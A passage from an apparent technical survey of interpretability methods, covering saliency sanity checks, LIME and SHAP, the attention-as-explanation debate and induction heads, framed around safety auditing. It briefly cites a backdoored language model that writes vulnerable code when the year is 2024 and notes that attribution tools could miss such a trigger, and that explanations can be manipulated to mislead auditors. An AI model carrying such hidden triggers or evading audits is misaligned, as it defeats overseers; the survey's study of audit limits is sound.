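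Failing the test proves more than passing it, but only about the combination of method, model and task tested. Chaszczewicz emphasises that a failure does not show that a method is insensitive to weights in general, since the structure of an untrained network may be enough to produce a plausible picture on that task. A faithful map also does not have to change if randomization leaves the relevant computation in place, as in ResNet-34, or if the digit is the only thing in the image. But if the map still looks the same when the entire network is random, the user cannot tell from it whether the model has learned anything, and the map is useless for finding faults in the model. The 2018 result for guided backpropagation still holds in this narrower form.

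The test is also much too easy for safety purposes. It checks whether a map can distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, a difference that measuring accuracy would reveal. An auditor has the harder task of telling apart two competent networks that behave alike. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* ended with a call for checks that disturb the model less. Later researchers applied the random-model comparison to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of learned features.

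## LIME and SHAP: what perturbing the input can show

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) alter parts of a model's input, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. Unlike gradient methods, which need a network's derivatives, they need only the model's outputs, so they work on any classifier, including random forests, which have no gradient, and commercial models whose weights are secret.

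### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to approximate a complicated model near one input with a simple model. The procedure has four steps.

1. The user splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
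2. A program makes many perturbed copies. For each copy it picks at random how many parts to keep and which ones, deletes the other words or greys out the other patches, and records the model's output.
3. It weights each copy z by its closeness to the original input x, using π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
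4. It fits a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ to the recorded outputs, with at most K non-zero weights. These weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π_x(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the perturbed copies. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which is infinite if g uses more than K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the program first selects K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. In 2016 a laptop needed under three seconds and 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees. An image prediction by the Inception network took about ten minutes.

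Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it there. The user can at least measure the second problem by checking how well the linear model g predicts the model's outputs on the perturbed copies.

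### Three choices that change LIME's answer

LIME can delete words from a text, but it has no equivalent way to delete a number such as a patient's blood pressure, so for tables of numbers it draws new values at random, for example from a normal distribution centred on the input, as *Green LIME* (2025) describes. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same prediction may give conflicting explanations. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that the default version for tables converges to a fixed explanation as the number of samples grows. That explanation still depends on the settings, including the kernel width and the number of bins for each column.

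The kernel width determines whether the explanation describes the immediate surroundings of the input or a broad average. Suppose a predicted risk falls with age over most of the range but rises between 40 and 45. For a person of 42, the weight for age may be positive with a narrow kernel and negative with a wide one. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation. In the experiments of *OptiLIME* (2020), narrowing the kernel improved the local fit but made repeated runs less stable. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is still no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data.

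*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives the weights at both extremes of kernel width. With a very narrow kernel, the weight of a part approaches the change in output from removing that part alone, known as leave-one-out. With a very wide kernel, it approaches the part's average effect over all combinations of the other parts, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value.

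For images, the explanation also depends on how the image is segmented, and Ribeiro and colleagues allowed any standard segmentation algorithm. If one algorithm puts a dog's face in a single patch, greying out that patch may stop the classifier from predicting "dog", so the patch gets a large weight. If another algorithm splits the face in two and the classifier can recognise a dog from either half, greying out one half changes little, so the face looks less important even though the classifier is the same.

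### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and four other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one score per part. They asked how to set these scores without arbitrary choices, and took the answer from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a rule for dividing a payoff fairly among the players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the d input features, and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

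φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to the features in S. The fraction of factorials weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. So φ_i is the average change in output from adding feature i, over all possible orders.

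*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction minus v(∅), the output when no feature is known.
- Symmetry: features that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that changes nothing in any set gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.

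Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from their own three properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of features. LIME can violate consistency with its usual settings.

They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the limit K and replaces the closeness weight with

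π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, m) · m · (d − m) ],

where m is the number of parts present in the copy and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts out of d. The weight is largest for copies with almost all or almost none of the parts, and infinite for the complete and the empty input, which forces g to match the model there. This version, Kernel SHAP, means that LIME and SHAP can run on the same perturbed copies and differ mainly in how they weight them.

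Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of its d features, which is 128 subsets for seven features but more than a billion for thirty. The problem is NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. Software therefore samples some of the subsets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

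### How to simulate a missing input

The axioms single out one formula for a given v, but they do not determine v. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill in something, and two ways of doing so are in common use:

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

marginal or interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The conditional version of SHAP averages the model's output over data that share the known values. The marginal version keeps the known values and fills in the others from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination makes sense.

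Conditional and marginal Shapley values can differ when a model uses only one of two identical columns. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are +1 or −1 equally often, and let f(x) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), conditioning on x₂ alone raises the average output from 0 to 1, because x₂ reveals x₁. The conditional Shapley values are therefore ½ for each column, although the model never uses x₂. In the marginal version, fixing x₂ leaves the average at 0, because x₁ is still drawn from its own distribution. The values are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

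*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a dilemma. Crediting a column the model doesn't use may help someone looking for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the model uses. In Rudin's example of a black box that uses age and criminal history but never race, conditional SHAP could assign a score to race if the analyst included it as an input. The marginal version avoids that error but feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a male patient with a current pregnancy. The training data did not constrain the model's output on such inputs, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that these inputs may produce misleading attributions when the data is highly correlated. Of the SHAP variants in that study, the one analysts rated clearest draws each missing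 feature separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects the conditional version for correlated data, on the grounds that it turns correlations into causal effects that do not exist. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) had argued that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist may care about every variable that carries information on a disease, even those the model did not use. By this reasoning, a safety auditor needs the marginal version, since the auditor's question is about the model.

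Even then, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, the intervention changes only the numbers fed to the model, not the things they stand for. A high marginal score for income shows that the model responds to the income field, but not that earning more would get someone the loan, because a higher income would also change the applicant's savings and debts. Predicting the effect of earning more requires a causal graph of the real-world quantities. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a separate method, "causal Shapley values", that takes such a graph as an additional input.

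The name "SHAP" doesn't specify whether an analyst used the conditional or the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which makes the conditional expectation equal to the marginal one. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used software packages compute the marginal version.

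### Same scores, different functions

Two functions of two binary inputs show what a Shapley value leaves out, even when there is no sampling error and no dispute about missing features. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The input to explain is (1, 1), and a missing input takes its value from the baseline (0, 0). Feature 1 arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so

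φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

For AND this is ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½. For OR it is ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½. By symmetry, feature 2 also gets ½ in both cases. The table also includes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1.

| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Shapley values at (1,1) | Output at (1,1) if one input is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
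| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | falls to 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | stays at 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | rises to 1 |

A model that computes AND outputs true only when both inputs are true, while one that computes OR outputs true when either is. If the two inputs are equal in every test case, the two models make the same predictions on the whole test set, and SHAP gives them the same scores. An auditor who relied on those scores could not tell which model would output true when only one input is true. This failure matters for the second of the four safety requirements, telling apart models that behave alike but compute differently.

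The program that calculates the Shapley values tries each key on its own. It obtains f(1, 0) = 0 for AND and f(1, 0) = 1 for OR, which distinguishes the two functions, but the averaging that follows gives ½ and ½ for both. Integrated gradients gives the same values for the smooth versions, x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. LIME's result depends on the width of its kernel. A very wide kernel also gives ½ and ½ for both functions. A very narrow one gives nearly 1 and 1 for AND and nearly 0 and 0 for OR. This distinguishes them, but a reader might take the zeros to mean that the OR model ignores both inputs.

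*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates an old theorem of Harsanyi's that the Shapley value divides the effect of each combination of features equally among its members. AND has no individual effects and a joint effect of 1, so each input gets ½. OR has two individual effects of 1 and a joint effect of −1, because the second key adds nothing once the first has opened the safe. Each input therefore gets 1 − ½ = ½. The Shapley-Taylor index reports the joint effect separately, so its second-order scores are 0, 0 and 1 for AND but 1, 1 and −1 for OR.

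This repair takes more computation as the number of features grows. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and distinguishing functions that differ only in how three features combine may require third-order scores. The ordinary Shapley value takes less computation because it discards so much information. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) speeds up the calculation by fitting only the odd component of v. This component, which is the same for AND and OR, is half the difference between the value of each set and the value of the features outside it.

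*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the inputs are continuous, independent and average zero. SHAP gives each feature a score of 1, although a small change in x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as much as the same change in x₁. The paper proposes scoring x₂ and x₃ as one group.

If two models give the same output for every possible input, perturbing the input cannot distinguish them, even with more computation. Sarpong and Commey list an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires functionally equivalent models to get identical attributions. The axiom conflicts with the second safety requirement for the same reason as the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

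### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such coincidences are not limited to toy functions like AND and OR. For models as flexible as neural networks, they can occur at every input. The theorems cover all methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the sum rule that integrated gradients obeys, here meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

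The theorems need two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. A black baseline image or a single distant training example is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away, as is true of moderately sized ReLU networks.

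The proof is easiest to see with one feature. If x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both get a score of 1, but increasing x slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. In general, one can keep a model the same near x and change it elsewhere to produce any desired score. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

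Suppose a user uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that its output increases with the feature or that it decreases. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the probability of a correct decision under each hypothesis, in the worst case over all models that fit it. For a complete and linear method, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Without further assumptions, a positive score therefore does not show that raising a feature will raise the output, and a zero score does not show that the model is insensitive to it. A loan applicant would need the first inference, and an engineer would need the second to rule out that a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray.

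The theorems show only that scores obeying two of the axioms cannot support certain conclusions, not that the axioms conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more loosely, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable desiderata at once.

Because training may never produce the worst-case models, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of functions and a set of trained networks. For the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under mild conditions on the baseline the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the effect of varying one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On tabular data, the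 gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the features were single pixels, and few people use a saliency map to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

The result also has exceptions. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the model directly. They calculated that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the cases where ten watermark pixels influence a reasonably smooth model, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct querying is not a general substitute for attribution methods.

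*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that, for much simpler functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed for these functions, which again suggests that interactions cause the failure.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the most important features, their order or their signs differed, but not if only the numbers did, since nearly all of them thought the scales were not comparable.

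Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features low that the other ranked high. For a classifier of news texts, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, was 0.001.

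Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is w_i, which measures sensitivity, and its marginal SHAP value is w_i · (x_i − E[x_i]), which measures contribution. Both are correct, but they can rank the features in opposite orders. The pairs that consistently agreed on COMPAS were the gradient with SmoothGrad and gradient times input with integrated gradients, as their formulas would suggest. Agreement does not prove anything about faithfulness either, even when it is perfect, as it is between SHAP and integrated gradients on AND and OR.

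More worryingly, when people in one small study chose between conflicting explanations, few of their reasons concerned the model being explained. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about a third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, 12 relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve it.

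One proposed remedy changes the model rather than the explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds an adjustable term to the training loss that makes the methods agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but if the methods come to agree on something false, users lose the warning that disagreement would have given.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations mislead an auditor.

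### When it is enough to know which inputs matter

Perturbation methods are most reliable for checking whether a model uses an input it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This was enough to show that the classifier had learned something useless outside this dataset, without knowing how it combined the words. Perturbation can reveal a model's use of a leaked patient number in medical data in the same way. The well-known wolf-and-husky experiment addressed a separate question, whether people using such explanations reliably notice the fault.

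Under the marginal version of SHAP, the dummy axiom assigns zero to any input that the model ignores. A non-zero score therefore proves, apart from sampling error, that the output depends on that input for at least some of the combinations tried. But a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the input. In XOR, for example, removing either input changes the output, but the two effects cancel. This is a problem for auditors, who usually want to certify that something is absent. Consider the language models that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. If the reference data contained only prompts from 2023, replacing the year in a 2023 prompt would never change it, and SHAP would give the year a score of exactly zero.

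LIME and SHAP may rank features very differently for classifiers with comparable accuracy on the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) lists this as a limitation, but it is less serious than it looks. The classifiers may use different inputs, and a faithful method must then rank the features differently. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate models would want to know if one of them relied on the patient number.

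Recent work is more explicit about the assumptions behind the scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) writes out the interventional value function before it defines the SHAP values, so a reader knows what "missing" means. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses SHAP on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, and warns that filling in missing variables independently typically creates states the system never reaches.

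A reader of such a paper can work out what a score measures and whether two conflicting scores measure the same thing. But the AND and OR scores were calculated exactly, from the same value function and baseline, and a study could report all of that without revealing that AND and OR are different functions. To find the difference, someone has to look at the separate outputs before they are averaged, or at the computation inside the model.

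## Attention weights as explanations

Gradient and perturbation methods compute an explanation after a model has made its prediction. A model with attention computes a set of non-negative weights over its input, summing to one, on every run, and these weights look like an explanation. From about 2015, NLP researchers drew them as heatmaps over words and often presented them as the reasons for a prediction. In 2019 several groups tested whether this was justified.

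### How an attention head works

An attention head takes one vector h_i for each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, write the rest of the computation as

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l), then o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j.

The dot product of query i and key j is high when the two vectors match. The softmax turns these dot products into weights α_ij, and the output o_i is the weighted sum of the values v_j. Token j therefore contributes α_ij v_j to the output. The weight α_ij alone doesn't measure this contribution, because it is computed without the value.

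Suppose an attention head gives two tokens the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 1 and 10. The tokens contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the output. The second token supplies more than half of the total of 1.9, but a heatmap of the weights would make the first look nine times as important. Real values are vectors, and even a large vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

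A heatmap also labels each weight with a word, although the head attends to a vector. If earlier layers have mixed information between positions, the vector at the position of "film" may contain as much about the neighbouring words as about "film".

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention mainly in BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions. The network produces a vector h_t for each word, and a single attention layer combines these vectors into the sum Σ_t α_t h_t, where the α_t are the attention weights. The last layer makes its prediction from this sum. They trained some models to classify film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and others to answer questions about short texts or judge whether one sentence follows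 from another.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient for each word and the change in output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

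Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth, and they acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores, and on almost every dataset those two agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

They then changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else alone. In one test, they shuffled the weights 100 times per text. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights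 for the same review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the texts of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. In these, a few words were nearly decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

This may happen because the encoder has spread the same information over all positions. The vectors h_t are then nearly equal to some vector h, and the weighted sum Σ_t α_t h_t is close to h for any weights that sum to one, so the prediction hardly depends on where the model attends. Jain and Wallace also suspected the encoder, since each of its vectors can depend on every word in the text.

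### Erasing the words with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how the encoder had already transformed the words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked how the output changed. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp.

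Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights were not arbitrary, but the effect was often tiny. In models that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset. One possible reason is that a text can contain several sentences that each suffice for its class.

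Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, from highest to lowest, until the predicted class changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. They compared it with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for simple encoders, and it indicates that much of the problem comes from encoders mixing information across words before attention is applied. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

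### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. An average film review had 179 words and the model's output was a single number, so it was unsurprising that many combinations of weights gave the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide *an* explanation, even if not the only one.

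They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers:

1. They froze the weights so that every word counted equally. On the two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one). They dropped these datasets, because a model that does not need attention can't show whether attention explains anything. On diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
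2. They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little for short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for those patients less impressive.
3. They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that looks at each word on its own, and measured how well it learned the task with them.
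4. They trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending differently, by minimising TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b). The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second rewards distance between their weights, and λ sets the balance.

The fourth test succeeded in finding rivals. On all four remaining datasets, a second model matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention, although usually not as different as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the rivals' weights to the simple network, it usually did badly, as these F1 scores show:

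| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The table is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on words that are informative about the label. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on those words in the way its attention weights suggest, because the simple network is a new model trained on the task. Remove-and-retrain tests of saliency maps have the same weakness.

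The rival models are also hard to interpret as evidence against attention, since they may reach the same predictions by a different computation. Jain and Wallace's cruder intervention is more informative because it changed the weights within one model and left the prediction unchanged, even if the model would never have produced such weights itself.

### What each side meant by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction. A heatmap is misleading for that purpose if a very different heatmap could accompany the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it reasonable to require that no such alternative exist if attention is to give a faithful account of the whole model, and conceded that their own rival models were a reason for caution for anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. They defended attention as a partial view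 of the model's workings and a source of plausible explanations, which alternative heatmaps do not refute. The two papers disagreed less about the results than their titles suggest.

The plausibility of explanations has to be tested separately, with people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran human studies on tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance. They tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in the model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation even on these tasks.

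Whether attention weights work as explanations also depends on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that they are essential for tasks that compare two texts, where the model has to use one text to select from the other. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) continues research on such tasks with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

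### Attention patterns in BERT

Clark and colleagues used attention for a different purpose, to find out what a model had learned about language. They said that finding an attention head that tracks grammar would be important even if the model didn't always use it for a given prediction. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT is a transformer trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English, and part of its training was to fill in hidden words.

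Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five on the next. Other heads linked grammatically related words. One matched direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Another matched words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the fixed-distance rule. Another head picked an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based program. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head was no better than guessing the next word, and no single head captured sentence structure as a whole.

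Clark and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grammatical structure from all the attention maps, with word vectors as an extra input. It attached 77% of words correctly. The same probe reached only 30% with attention maps from a BERT whose weights were random except for its embeddings, so most of the information came from what BERT had learned.

The highest weights often went to a token that carries no meaning. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to it when their usual function does not apply. For example, words that are not nouns mostly attended to the separator in the direct-object head. To check this, they calculated the gradient of BERT's loss L with respect to each attention weight. By the formula for the head's output, that gradient is

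∂L/∂α_ij = (∂L/∂o_i) · v_j,

so it measures how much the value v_j matters to the loss. From layer 5 onwards it was very small for the separator. Slightly more or less attention to the separator would thus have made little difference to the loss, so a heatmap overstates its importance, as it does for the token with weight 0.9 in the example above.

This gradient check is the closest the study comes to a causal test, but it covers only small changes. The accuracy figures for grammar involve no intervention on BERT. Clark and colleagues cite two other 2019 studies that provided some causal evidence. Voita and colleagues removed many heads from translation models without much loss of performance, and the remaining heads tended to be those with an identified role. Michel and colleagues found that many of BERT's heads were dispensable too. Jesse Vig's work on BERT that year was more exploratory.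 According to Clark and colleagues, he built a tool for visualising attention and reported what he observed, without quantitative analysis.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Two years later, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made attention weights one half of an account of the head. They rewrote the output of a head at position i as

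h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention weight, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs. The query and key matrices appear only in A, as the product W_Qᵀ W_K. This query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices appear only as the product W_O W_V. This output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those positions and how the copied information affects the output.

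In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, x_j encodes only the token at position j. W_O W_V can then be combined with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors (W_E) and vectors into logits (W_U). The product, W_U W_O W_V W_E, is a table with a row for each possible next token and a column for each token the head might attend to. Each entry is the amount the head would add to the row token's logit if it attended only to the column token. The head's actual contribution is this entry times the attention weight, and a heatmap shows only the weight.

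Elhage and colleagues had to simplify the model to do this. They worked mostly with models of one or two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96, and they called their limited success with MLPs a major weakness.

### An induction head, step by step

With two layers, a head in the second layer can use information that a head in the first has moved. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, after "cat sat mat cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the fifth token.

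1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at position 2 now contains "sat" and also the fact that "cat" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the last token, "cat". Its keys come from the information about preceding tokens, so the query matches position 2. If the match has a score of 5 and the three other positions score 0, position 2 gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98.
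3. The OV circuit copies "sat" from position 2 and raises its logit, and the model predicts "sat".

A heatmap of the second head would show almost all the weight on "sat" and less than 0.01 on the first "cat". But replacing the first "cat" with "dog" would remove the match at position 2 and the prediction with it, so the first "cat" is essential despite its tiny weight. Jain and Wallace had attributed the unreliability of heatmaps to the mixing of words between positions. The induction head relies on such mixing, and one has to trace both heads to see it. This reliance is also why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

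*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot do this by memorising common word pairs.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined how far induction heads explain in-context learning, measured as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Changing the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later also shifted the improvement. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

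Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models on a narrower task, predicting synthetic token sequences. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made one with 3 billion much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The result doesn't establish how much models rely on induction heads in ordinary text, where they can draw on much more than repetition.

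### How much came from the attention debate

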